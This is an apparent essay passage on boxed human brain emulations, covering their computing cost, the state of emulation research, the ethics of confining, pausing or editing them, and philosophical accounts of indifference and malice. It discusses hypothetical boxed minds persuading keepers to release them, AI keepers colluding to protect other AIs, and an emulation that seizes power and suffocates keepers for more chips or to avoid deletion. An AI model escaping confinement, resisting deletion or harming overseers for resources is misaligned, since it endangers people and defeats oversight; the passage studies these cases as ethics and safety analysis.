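According to a forecast used in the memo, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all of them together could run 2,000 emulations, and a more realistic 1% of them could run 20. Running 300 million copies, in line with Karnofsky's estimate for trained AI, would take 6 trillion chips, or 150,000 times the forecast supply.

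An emulation is also a very expensive worker. The author compares it with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. An hour of human work from an emulation running at five times human speed would cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate. At ordinary speed, it would cost 200 times that rate. Few people would pay this much for a copy of someone they could hire, unless they needed that person's knowledge or loyalty.

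Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does, could greatly reduce the computing each mind needs. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain's useful work. One H100 can do about that many on the kinds of arithmetic it was designed for. If each mind needed only one chip, the 40 million chips could run 40 million minds instead of 2,000.

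Nobody knows whether distillation could go that far. The memo's author guesses that it could reproduce a person's next few seconds with fairly little computation, but is much less confident about how their beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. To learn that, the smaller network might need examples from an emulation that had lived through those years. Like any learned imitation of a brain, it might also behave unpredictably in new situations. Distillation is therefore one of the least reliable ways to preserve the original's conscience, although it takes the least computation to produce a large population of copies.

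### How far the technology has got

All these estimates assume that somebody can make an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal processes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of that person would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

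By this standard, nobody has fully emulated even a worm. The table below shows how far researchers have got with the animals they have studied most for emulation.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Single neurons recorded at once | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half | Basic crawling towards a chemical |
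| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | 70–80% | Eye control, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Part of the brain | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in patients | Whole brain, with guessed wiring |

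Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986 but still have no working emulation of it, partly because the wiring doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or how unconnected neurons interact. In 2023, researchers used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Recording is also difficult because the worm keeps bending and twisting its head, which makes the cells inside hard to track.

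The best worm model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. It wriggles through simulated liquid in a realistic zigzag, but it can't learn. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

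Fly researchers have had more success. In 2024, a group built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the fly's complete wiring diagram. They fitted only the overall strength of the synapses to data, and the model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. This is strong evidence that wiring can reveal a great deal about what a circuit does. However, the researchers tested the model mainly on feeding and grooming, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. It also leaves out most of the chemicals that change a fly's mood or alertness, and it can't form memories or feel resentment.

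Light scatters in thick tissue, so microscopes can't record single neurons throughout a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no realistic way to do so soon. Researchers would have to work out how the neurons behave from their structure and chemistry alone, which they haven't yet mastered even in small animals. The human brain is about 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. The biggest piece of it that researchers have mapped in detail is about a cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 neurons.

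Tracing neurons is quickly getting easier. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, cuts the work people must do to check the traces by a factor of about 80. He thinks an accurate model of a fly or fish brain could arrive within three to eight years, and a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars. His optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal.

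AI could bring these dates forward a lot, but Schons doubts that it will speed up every step, because much of the work involves handling tissue. According to the memo, even in the extreme case where superintelligent AI takes over the research, a human emulation would take at least six months and more probably over a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks. This estimate is a more useful guide than a date in the 2040s, because it depends on chemistry rather than on guesses about how fast AI will improve.

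### Limits that could disappear

Some limits on an emulation's power are likely to last longer than others. The physical limits include the time signals take to travel between chips, the heat chips give off, and the pace at which cells grow, which stays the same however quickly the emulation thinks. Better designs could shorten the signal delays, for example by packing memory and processors closer together, but no design can remove the delays in an experiment with living cells.

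The price is a much less dependable limit. If the cost of computing halves every two years, an emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour in 2026 would cost about $20 an hour in 2048, around Schons's optimistic date for the first one. Computing might not keep getting cheaper at that rate. But if scanning and biology delay emulation for decades, hardware could be cheap and plentiful by the time the first emulation is ready to run, which is the situation that worried Salamon. The figure of 2,000 emulations is therefore good evidence about what could happen now, but not about what could happen once emulation arrives.

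Other limits exist only because the emulation is isolated. It may have no laboratory, no colleagues to correct its mistakes and no way to order a part or rent another computer. The same limits make Gwern's chamber so unattractive, and for a boxed emulation they may matter more than the speed of its chips. They are also the easiest to remove. A keeper could remove most of them in an afternoon by plugging in a network cable, without waiting for new inventions or lower prices.

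## Does the box remove the danger, and may a person be kept in it?

An emulation stays disconnected from the network only as long as its keepers want it to, and they run it because they want something from it. Nobody would pay $40,000 an hour to run a mind that had no effect on anyone outside the box. But if it does affect people outside, it has some influence over the world, which it might use badly.

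The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this dilemma in 2010 when he considered a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would develop very intelligent machines inside a simulated world and let nothing out until they knew the machines were safe. He concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because people would have to observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, and whatever they saw could change what they did next.

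He added that a leakproof box would also have to keep out information about people, since a mind that understood its keepers could work out how to influence them. A box holding an emulation can't meet this condition, because the emulation already knows about people when it is switched on. A copied nurse, for example, would speak the keepers' language and remember years of dealing with tired people on night shifts.

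Chalmers was most pessimistic about superintelligence, which he thought would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, he says such a mind would be as far beyond the cleverest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. An emulation running at five times human speed would have a much smaller advantage in an argument. Chalmers thought isolation was more likely to work with less powerful minds, and that it was worth trying even if it might fail.

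### How much comes out

Suppose the keepers want the emulation of a chemist to help them find a new antibiotic. If they let nothing out, she can neither hurt nor help anyone. Even reading her notes would let something out. Chalmers says in his reply that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He imagines a more advanced civilisation running millions of simulations unwatched and collecting statistics at the end. But the statistics are an output too, and presumably somebody acts on them, so running the simulations unwatched would reduce the influence of the minds inside without ending it.

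Suppose the keepers give the chemist a list of 20 compounds and accept only a yes or a no for each. She can give about a million different sets of answers (2²⁰), but each set can only recommend compounds the keepers were already willing to test. She could waste their money by recommending useless ones. She could hurt patients only if the keepers trusted her enough to skip the usual safety trials. The harm she can do depends less on how much she is allowed to say than on what the keepers risk by relying on her answers. A single false "yes" could be catastrophic if they had asked her whether an incoming missile was real.

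In open conversation, she could suggest a compound that nobody had thought of, which is probably why her keepers wanted a chemist. She could also ask how the last test went, get to know the keepers and raise subjects they hadn't asked about, including her own situation. Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five private role-play games and reports that he persuaded the other player to release him in three. This is weak evidence because there were few games, the players knew that nothing dangerous would get out, and the conversations were kept secret.

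A mind's influence therefore tends to increase with its usefulness, but the danger need not increase as fast. Prosecutors get useful testimony from criminals they don't trust, because they can compare it with other evidence. A useful mind will influence its keepers, but this leads to disaster only if the mind uses its influence badly and the keepers rely on the mind for something important that they can't check.

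### Keepers with good reasons

The keeper of an emulated human might open her box because he correctly believed he was holding an innocent person prisoner. In most stories about boxed minds, the keeper is tricked, but she wouldn't need to lie to him. If she truthfully told him that she had committed no crime and missed her sister, training in spotting manipulation wouldn't help him. His employers could hire keepers who never felt sorry for anyone, but those would be the worst people to give complete power over her.

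Some people already feel a little of this sympathy for much less human systems. In *sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor finds Anthropic's language model Opus 4.6 "mind-shaped" enough that they would prefer not to make it suffer, and compares this to not tormenting flies for fun. An emulation that remembered its own childhood would presumably arouse much stronger sympathy.

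The keeper might also be an AI. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI that saw confinement and shutdown as harms might have a motive to protect other AIs from their overseers. Nobody has shown that current models collude for this reason.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers isn't sure he agrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign. The objection is simpler for an emulated human, because if she is benign, never releasing her means imprisoning an innocent person for as long as the computer runs.

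### What the safety tests would do to her

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be very hard to make a mind like this safe without mistreating it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thoughts are incoherent, so the company adjusts her brain for the equivalent of millions of years until she can think clearly. It then tests her values by letting her believe she has escaped and offering her apparent chances to copy herself or wipe out her enemies. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. Refining her goals takes about 10 million years of her time and just under two years outside.

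Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story, including confinement. Emma wants to leave, and OpenMind stops her whenever she tries. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement wrongs her because it wrongs an innocent human prisoner. OpenMind could give her more freedom inside her simulated world, but they reply that nobody would excuse imprisoning an innocent human because the prison was pleasant.

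They are right about prisons, but people accept some confinement of the innocent. Doctors may be right to quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, even though that person has done nothing wrong. Emma's innocence rules out punishment as a reason for holding her, but there could still be other reasons.

The company also monitors Emma's thoughts and behaviour constantly, usually without her knowledge, because it wants to know what she would do unobserved. It might eventually shape her to agree to this, but Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that comes from deception and brainwashing. Telling her about the monitoring would be fairer but less informative. Researchers face the same conflict with existing AI. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that many standard safety evaluations deceive a model about its situation.

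Alteration is harder to defend. When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AIs, the company deletes the belief. The company also impairs her ability to seek power or improve herself. It could compensate by strengthening some of her other abilities, but Bradley and Saad argue that choosing a person's abilities for her is a minor variation on the same wrong.

Bradley and Saad object to the more tempting answer of making Emma glad to be where she is. They compare her case with that of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun, and it does so in ecstasy. Bradley and Saad doubt that making such an instrument is acceptable, but they think Emma's case would be worse. OpenMind can't write her values in at the start, so it would have to produce her contentment by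 the same manipulation it was trying to excuse. She should also be free to reconsider her values later, and she might then stop being content.

OpenMind could also argue that Emma's life is good overall and that it would never have created her without the tests. Bradley and Saad borrow Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. The final Emma's pleasures also can't make up for what happened to earlier versions that the company deleted.

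The company could also argue that if it slowed down to treat Emma well, less scrupulous rivals would get ahead and treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared. This is a good reply to a company deciding whether to build Emma, but it is less helpful once she exists, because releasing her might endanger many people who had no part in creating her. Bradley and Saad also say that her makers can hardly plead self-defence, since they created her knowing the danger. That increases what they owe Emma, but it doesn't make bystanders safer.

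A program may have no interests at all, but Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's below 1%. At 1%, mistreating her for 10 million years would be as bad in expectation as mistreating someone who certainly mattered for 100,000 years. The durations are invented, but the example shows that even a small chance that she matters can make very long mistreatment very bad in expectation.

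The argument applies most strongly to a generic emulation like Emma, whom the company has to make coherent by trial and error. A faithful copy of a decent adult would already have her own values and could understand an honest explanation of her situation. Her keepers wouldn't need most of the brainwashing, but they would still have to justify keeping her in the box.

### A volunteer who changes her mind

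Suppose the nurse agrees to a scan that will destroy her brain. She signs a form saying that her copy will stay in the box for two years while researchers study it. The copy runs at five times human speed. After four months, which feel like 20 months to the copy, she asks to leave.

If the nurse understood the plan and signed without pressure, the keepers have a much better defence for starting the emulation than OpenMind had. It is less clear whether her signature binds the copy. The copy remembers signing and may think of the promise as her own. But if the keepers had made two copies, both would remember signing, although nobody had asked either of them. The nurse may also have imagined two years in the box, not the ten that the copy would experience at this speed. And nobody could have told her what it would be like, or how badly the isolation would affect her.

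Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw whenever they like, whatever they signed. Bradley and Saad give a reason to treat emulations similarly. Emma's mind changes so much during her training that her earlier consent wouldn't show that she still consented. They would also demand better evidence of consent when the procedure mainly benefits other people, as when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. On this view, the nurse's consent allowed the keepers to begin, but it no longer justifies her confinement once she asks to leave.

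There are exceptions even in medicine. Researchers sometimes deliberately infect volunteers who have agreed to stay isolated until they are no longer infectious. A volunteer who changed her mind could refuse further tests, but she couldn't reasonably insist on taking a crowded train home while still infectious. The risk to other passengers, rather than the consent form she had signed, would then justify keeping her isolated.

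In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask how American law might deal with such a risk if some future AIs had the rights of natural persons. They compare a dangerous AI to people in quarantine, in involuntary psychiatric care or in custody before trial. The state can restrict these people's freedom in order to protect others, but it should use the least restrictive means that will work, give them a fair hearing and review its decision. To decide what procedure is fair, American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to lead to a wrong decision and what the government is trying to protect. They require clear and convincing evidence before the state can commit someone to psychiatric care.

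The nurse stands to lose a great deal, and her keepers could easily be wrong about her, since nobody has experience predicting what emulations will do. But the harm they fear could be enormous. Suppose they think there is a one in 100,000 chance that she would cause a disaster that killed ten million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which might seem enough to justify holding her forever.

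The same arithmetic could justify locking up many virologists. Bradley and Saad argue similarly against destroying Emma, likening it to assassinating innocent scientists because of what they might do with their abilities. The keepers therefore need some evidence about this nurse in particular. They might reply that she, unlike a virologist, could make a thousand copies of herself. That is a good reason to deny her access to her own files, but not to stop her from phoning her sister.

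The nurse's confinement partly resembles quarantine, because her speed and the ease of copying her are dangerous through no fault of her own. But quarantine can usually end once a test shows that the infection has cleared, whereas her abilities won't go away and no test could prove that she would never misuse them. To that extent, her confinement is more like preventive detention, in which the state holds people for what they might do. This is much more controversial, since nobody can disprove a prediction about their own future conduct. If the nurse had to prove that she was harmless, she would never get out, so a fair review would have to require her keepers to prove that she was dangerous.

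Alexander and Simon suggest that every AI person could choose an agent in advance to argue its case. The nurse could have chosen her sister before the scan. They also suggest, less convincingly, that an AI might need a robust inclination to act morally before it could qualify as a natural person. Callous humans are still persons, so it would be strange if their copies weren't.

### Pausing, deleting and editing

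Alexander and Simon emphasize that an AI's keepers can pause it. People in quarantine lose part of their lives, while a suspended AI feels nothing, doesn't age and can later resume where it stopped. They therefore treat suspension as a loss of liberty, not of life, and think the law would allow it in almost every case where safety required it.

If a pause is enough to protect the public, deletion is very hard to justify. Storing the nurse would cost a tiny fraction of the cost of running her, and she would be as harmless in storage as if she were deleted. Chalmers drew a similar distinction in 2010, when he wrote that switching off a simulated world of conscious beings would be a form of genocide, but that people could slow the simulation down and use the time to work on others.

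A pause would still harm a copied human more than Alexander and Simon's account suggests. If the nurse's mother is 75 and the pause lasts 15 years, the nurse may never speak to her again. Keepers would also find it easy to extend a pause, because a paused prisoner cannot complain. Alexander and Simon accept that a pause that never ends is equivalent to deletion, so they would limit how long a pause can last and require regular reviews.

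Her keepers' power to pause her at any moment is also an argument for giving her more freedom, because they risk less by letting her talk to friends or do a job. This argument would fail if she could run on a computer they didn't control.

The keepers could also edit out the nurse's wish to leave. Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining to the psychiatric medication that courts sometimes impose, and say that courts should scrutinise such retraining very closely. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) recommends reversible edits and as little deletion as possible, which here would mean saving the nurse's unedited state before changing anything. The saved version would still want to leave, though, and the edited version's contentment would show only that the edit had worked.

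### What her anger would show

Suppose the keepers refuse to let the nurse go, and she becomes furious, insults them and says she hopes the building burns down. Her outburst is only weak evidence that she is hostile to humanity, though the keepers may feel it proves them right, because most decent people would be angry if someone locked them up. Say the keepers had thought there was a 10% chance that she was hostile. If 90% of hostile emulations and 80% of friendly ones would rage at their keepers in her position, her outburst should raise that estimate only to about 11%.

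Good behaviour wouldn't reveal much more. Bradley and Saad point out that prisoners have strong reasons to behave well even if they don't share the prison's aims. A clever emulation that cared about nobody might always behave well for the same reasons.

The keepers could learn more by noticing who she is angry with. If she hates the director but asks the night keeper whether his chest pains have gone, she still cares about some people. If she wants to hurt the director's children, her hostility has spread well beyond the person who locked her up.

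Anger can be dangerous even in someone who wishes humanity well. She might hurt bystanders while trying to get at the director, and if a government ran the box, she might come to blame the public that elected it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will affect the systems' behaviour whatever the systems' moral status, so safety researchers should care about these states too. Alexander and Simon think that AIs without legal status could become more hostile because people denied it to them.

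They also expect a credible guarantee of survival to make an AI less likely to resist a pause. Suppose the nurse values her future at 1,000 and thinks that half of all pauses are permanent. Accepting a pause then means an expected loss of 500. If a guarantee reduced the chance that a pause is permanent to 1%, the expected loss would be 10. But she would have to believe the guarantee, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could credibly commit to not shutting AIs down.

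If the keepers treat the emulated person badly for long enough, they may no longer be able to tell whether she was hostile from the beginning. To find out, they could start another copy from her first day and treat that copy better, but they would then be confining two people.

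## Is indifference to human welfare a kind of malevolence?

Unlike an angry emulation, an indifferent one might let its keepers die without having any feelings about them. People would probably call it evil. "Malevolent" comes from the Latin for wishing someone ill, and whether people should also use that word depends partly on how much blame a mind deserves for harm it never wished on anybody.

### Five landlords

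A landlord rents out a flat with an old boiler that can leak carbon monoxide. If he blocks the flue because he hates the tenant and wants her to fall ill, he is malicious. If he has nothing against her but blocks it because he enjoys watching people suffer, he is sadistic. He is callous if he knows the fumes are making her ill and leaves the boiler alone because a new one costs £2,000. He is reckless if he knows the boiler might leak and takes the chance, though he may be fond of her and horrified if she is harmed. An investor in another country who owns a share of the building and has never wondered who lives there simply lacks concern.

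If the tenant happened to move out the day before the leak, the sadist and the landlord who hates her would be disappointed, and the reckless landlord would be relieved. The callous one keeps his £2,000 either way, so he would feel much the same. The investor would never know that anything had happened.

People might call both the callous landlord and the investor indifferent. Lillehammer, in *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, distinguishes failing to notice someone's pain from noticing it and not caring. Failing to notice isn't always innocent, because people who don't care about something have little reason to find out about it. If the investor throws away the safety reports unread, his ignorance begins to look like the landlord's callousness.

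Psychologists make a similar distinction between psychopathy and sadism. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* emphasizes a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt above the other traits of psychopathy, which is different from wanting other people to suffer. In 2013, the psychologist Erin Buckels and two colleagues tested the difference by letting volunteers hurt an innocent stranger. When this was easy, people with high scores for psychopathy or sadism did it more than others. When the volunteers first had to work for the chance, only the sadists were willing. Someone can have both traits, but a psychopath who isn't also a sadist is more like the callous landlord than the one who blocks the flue.

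### Wanting harm and not minding it

On the narrow view, only the sadist and the landlord who hates the tenant are malevolent, because only they want her to suffer. Hume, in *Of malice and envy*, similarly defines malice as an "unprovok'd desire of producing evil to another". He thinks it arises because people judge their own happiness by the happiness around them. Somebody else's misery can therefore make their own lives seem better, much as the same water feels hotter to a cold hand than to a hot one.

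A malicious person of this kind can't get what he wants unless somebody suffers, whereas the callous landlord would be happy to install a boiler if it were free. The two may seem similar because, strictly speaking, the malicious person wants the misery as a means of feeling better.

The wide view also counts the callous landlord as malevolent, because he knows what he is doing to the tenant and does it anyway. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, gives this view some support. He says that if someone treads on his hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they did it in contemptuous disregard of his existence or out of a malevolent wish to injure him, but he wouldn't resent it in the same way. He thinks people demand some goodwill from one another, or at least an absence of ill will and indifferent disregard. Still, he lists indifference and malevolence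 separately, which suggests that two different attitudes can deserve the same reaction.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes indifference from ill will. In her example, Jeanne hurts Joseph's feelings by saying something rude. If Jeanne comes from a place where nobody minds such language, the hurt is an accident. If she is letting off steam after a long day and his feelings don't stop her, she shows a lack of good will. If she wants to hurt him, she shows ill will, because wanting someone to suffer for its own sake inherently conflicts with morality, while wanting to let off steam does not. Arpaly thinks ill will makes the same wrong more blameworthy, other things being equal. But she adds that indifference that allows someone to kill for profit is much worse than a taste for unnerving one's subordinates.

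She later developed these ideas with Timothy Schroeder in *In Praise of Desire*, which treats good will as wanting the right things for their own sake. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think people deserve praise only when they act from good will, but can deserve blame without ill will, because moral indifference is enough. So if the callous landlord replaces the boiler only because an inspector is coming, he deserves no praise for saving the tenant's life. If he leaves it and she dies, his lack of ill will toward her doesn't excuse him.

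Philosophers disagree along similar lines about evil, a word that many of them keep for the worst wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) surveys theories that require malice or pleasure in doing wrong, and others that require neither. Claudia Card defines evils as reasonably foreseeable, intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs, whatever the motive. Matthew Kramer accepts heartlessness and recklessness as motives, as well as sadism. The most persuasive example against requiring malice is a driver who routinely runs down pedestrians because he is indifferent to their welfare, and feels nothing about it. He doesn't want anybody hurt, but it would be odd to deny that he is evil.

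Those who count indifference as evil disagree about how complete it has to be. Eve Garrard thinks evildoers are entirely unmoved by considerations that ought to decide what they do. An example is a man who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean and doesn't see her life as any reason to wade in. Critics object that Garrard's theory wouldn't count a man as evil if he felt slightly inclined to save the child, but not enough to get wet.

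Todd Calder avoids this problem by comparing the harm with the goal. On his account, someone does evil if they want a serious harm, or something they can't have without it, for a goal that isn't worth the harm. Clean clothes aren't worth a child's life, whether or not the man felt slightly inclined to save her.

Without a limit like this, the wide view would cover nearly everyone. Lillehammer points out that most people are indifferent to most things by default, since nobody can care about what they have never heard of. Even people who know about a harm often disregard it. Many have read about conditions in clothing factories and still buy the cheapest shirt. They may deserve criticism, but calling them malevolent would make the word much weaker. Defenders of the wide view should therefore require, in addition to indifference, knowledge of a serious harm and a goal too small to justify it.

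With these limits, the wide view describes something very bad, but "malevolence" is a misleading name for it. Trade and threats work better on people who don't care than on people who want to do harm, so anybody dealing with a dangerous mind needs to know which kind it is. "Callousness" is a clearer name, and callousness can deserve as much blame as malice. The choice of word could also affect how the mind's keepers treat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people take "evil" to imply a fixed character, which may make isolation or execution look like the only possible response. Keepers who saw an emulation that way might never look for a fault they could repair.

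### What lawyers mean by malice

Lawyers use "malice" much more broadly than most people do. Under California's penal code, malice is express when a killer deliberately intends to take a life unlawfully. It is implied when there is no considerable provocation, or when the circumstances of the killing show "an abandoned and malignant heart". In practice, courts ask whether the killer knew the act endangered life and did it anyway.

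Legally, a killer can act with malice without disliking the victim. In 1946, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had shot a 13-year-old friend in a game of Russian roulette. The boys were on good terms and the shooter hadn't expected the gun to fire, but the court found malice in his disregard of the danger.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, reaches a similar result without using the word. It treats a killing as murder if the killer acts purposely or knowingly, or recklessly in circumstances that show extreme indifference to the value of human life. Other reckless killings are manslaughter. Acting recklessly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If an old boiler killed a tenant, the landlord might be guilty of manslaughter if he had guessed that it was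 probably safe, but might be guilty of murder if he had already seen two tenants carried out unconscious.

These rules are good evidence that people who have to grade killings think extreme disregard for life can be as serious as an intention to kill, but they reveal little about the ordinary meaning of malevolence. In English law, a husband who gives his dying wife a fatal overdose out of love, and at her request, kills her with malice aforethought because he intends her death. In a 1957 case, a man had torn a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the coins inside, and the escaping gas had partly suffocated a woman next door. The appeal court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked, when the question was whether he had intended or foreseen the harm. The Model Penal Code dropped "malice" and listed extreme indifference separately from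 purpose and knowledge, which suggests that its drafters thought it equally grave but distinct.

The law also does not punish indifference by itself. In most American states, a stranger who watches a child drown commits no crime, however little he cares. Even when a fault of character leads to harm, it may not be a crime. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, gives the example of a driver who fails to notice a pedestrian because he is checking his reflection in the mirror. A court would still have to decide whether his vanity made him criminally negligent.

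### An emulation that ignores everybody

An emulated mathematician who spends all her time on number theory and ignores her keepers' messages isn't malevolent on the narrow view, because she doesn't want anyone to suffer. She isn't malevolent on the wide view either, because there is no harm for her to disregard. She may not even be rude, because keepers who hold her in a box can't expect much friendliness. Strawson says that the goodwill people demand from one another depends on their relationship.

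It is also hard to tell whether she is indifferent. Lillehammer argues that calling someone indifferent is partly a claim about what they would do in other circumstances. If the mathematician ignores a keeper's unspoken sadness, the logs of her silence would not show whether she would reply if he asked for help, or only if he offered her more computing time.

If the night keeper collapsed and the mathematician could sound an alarm in a second, her silence would be harmful. Some philosophers think a disposition to do such things is enough to make a person evil, even if the occasion never comes. Luke Russell supports this with the case of a killer who broods over an attack for a long time before carrying it out. It seems wrong to say that the killer becomes evil only when the shooting starts. But the mathematician, unlike the killer, has no plan, and her character is untested, as most people's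 are. Her keepers have some reason to be careful with the alarm system, but no reason yet to blame her.

### Keepers who die for computing power

Another emulation, an accurate copy of a healthy adult, has gained control of the building's power supply. It wants to run on more chips, so it diverts electricity from the ventilation in a sealed control room. Two keepers asleep there suffocate, as it knew they would.

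This emulation isn't malevolent in the narrow sense, because it would have been just as content to get its extra chips if the keepers had gone home early. It is clearly malevolent in the wide sense, and Card, Kramer and Calder would have grounds for calling what it did evil. If the law treated it as a person, a prosecutor wouldn't need to mention extreme indifference, because it killed the keepers knowingly. The rule about extreme indifference would matter if the emulation had thought there was only a one in five chance that they would die.

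Suppose instead that the ventilation fails by itself, which frees some power, and the emulation keeps quiet. The law often treats such silence very differently from killing, unless the emulation has a duty to report faults. Morally, the difference seems small when a warning would take one line of text.

Its reason for wanting the power matters more. If it wanted to finish a chess problem sooner, its goal was trivial compared with two lives. If its keepers were about to delete it and it could survive only by moving to other chips, it was more like a shipwrecked sailor who pushes two others off a raft. Two deaths are still worse than one, so Calder's comparison would count against it, but few people would think it as heartless.

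It may also never have thought about the keepers. After watching the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, Hannah Arendt concluded that he had no monstrous motives and simply hadn't thought about what he was doing. Her account is controversial, but it raises the possibility that someone can take part in an enormous evil through thoughtlessness. Thoughtlessness would not excuse an emulation that had worked beside the keepers for months and could have checked the room with a single query.

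### A conscience lost in copying

Now suppose a copying error has left the emulation of a kind nurse unable to feel concern for anyone, but otherwise clear-headed. She can explain why killing is wrong and predict how the keepers' families will grieve, but none of this moves her, and she cuts off the keepers' ventilation to get the extra chips.

The closest human comparison is the simplified psychopath of philosophical debate, who is generally rational but can't see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them.

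One dispute is over whether such a person knows that killing is wrong. Under the M'Naghten rules, the traditional legal test of insanity, the accused is insane if a disease of the mind left them unable to know what they were doing or that it was wrong. Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, hold that nobody can truly believe an act is wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it. On their view, psychopaths know at most that other people disapprove. Externalists think that knowing right from wrong takes only intelligence, which psychopaths have. The nurse's copy is an awkward case for internalists, because the nurse understood that killing was wrong, and the copy has all her memories and can give all her reasons. Internalists would have to say that the copying error destroyed this knowledge but left the copy able to talk about it as well as the nurse could.

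David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they therefore lack criminal responsibility. Both steps can be challenged, because someone who lacks sympathy can still feel fear or pride, and people can be insensitive to a reason in more than one way. Arpaly distinguishes people who can't see a moral consideration from people who see it but aren't moved enough. An overbearing mother who can't understand what is wrong with running her grown son's life is an example of the first kind. A woman who knows she ought to return a friend's book but stays at home because it is freezing is an example of the second. The nurse's copy sees everything the nurse would see, so she is closer to the woman with the book, except that she can't be moved at all.

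*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) places Gary Watson in the middle of the main positions on psychopaths' moral responsibility. Watson thinks psychopaths can be cruel, because their cruelty expresses their own judgments about what to do. But he doesn't think it makes sense to hold them accountable, since they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that moral demands rely on. Dana Nelkin denies that they are even cruel. She argues that although they fail to respect people, disrespect requires some grasp of what they are failing to respect. Talbert thinks that psychopaths can be cruel and that their victims may justifiably resent them.

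He supports this by imagining two people who knowingly injure you to get something they want, without asking whether it is justified. One could have understood why it was wrong, and the other is a psychopath who never could. They knew the same facts and acted for the same reasons, so he doesn't see why an unused ability should make only the first person a fit target for resentment. This is persuasive about how a victim would feel, but less so about what the psychopath deserves, because people ordinarily excuse those who couldn't have done better.

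Levy argues in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions lack the kind of content that would justify full blame. Breaking the rule against hurting people is less bad if someone learned it without appreciating what it is to be hurt. This excuse fits the nurse's copy poorly, because she learned the rule as other people do and can remember sitting with frightened patients and caring how they felt.

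The nurse's copy has a better excuse, though, than someone born without concern for others. Strawson observes that people resent an act less when they can say the person "wasn't himself", for example because of great strain or hypnosis. The nurse would have been appalled by what her copy did, and somebody else introduced the technical fault that caused it. If the makers skipped a test that would have found the fault, they deserve most of the blame.

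Strawson thinks people tend to give up resentment toward someone who has no moral sense at all and take what he calls the objective attitude. They treat the person as a problem to manage, cure or avoid. As he puts it, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The copy's keepers could therefore stop her without deciding that she was wicked. They could also offer to repair her, but they shouldn't infer much from a refusal. She doesn't care about anybody, so she may not see the loss of her concern as worth fixing.

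Nelkin defends her position with a reversed case, a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. He gives them pleasure because he likes watching it, never for their sake. She says this isn't kindness and that, by the same reasoning, a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel. Talbert replies that the psychopath who gives pleasure would at least be amiable. People still thank a stranger who says a favour was a pleasure, even when they believe him. Keepers might reasonably be grateful to an emulation that treated them well because it enjoyed seeing them happy, but they would be relying on its tastes staying the same.

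### Revenge on the captors

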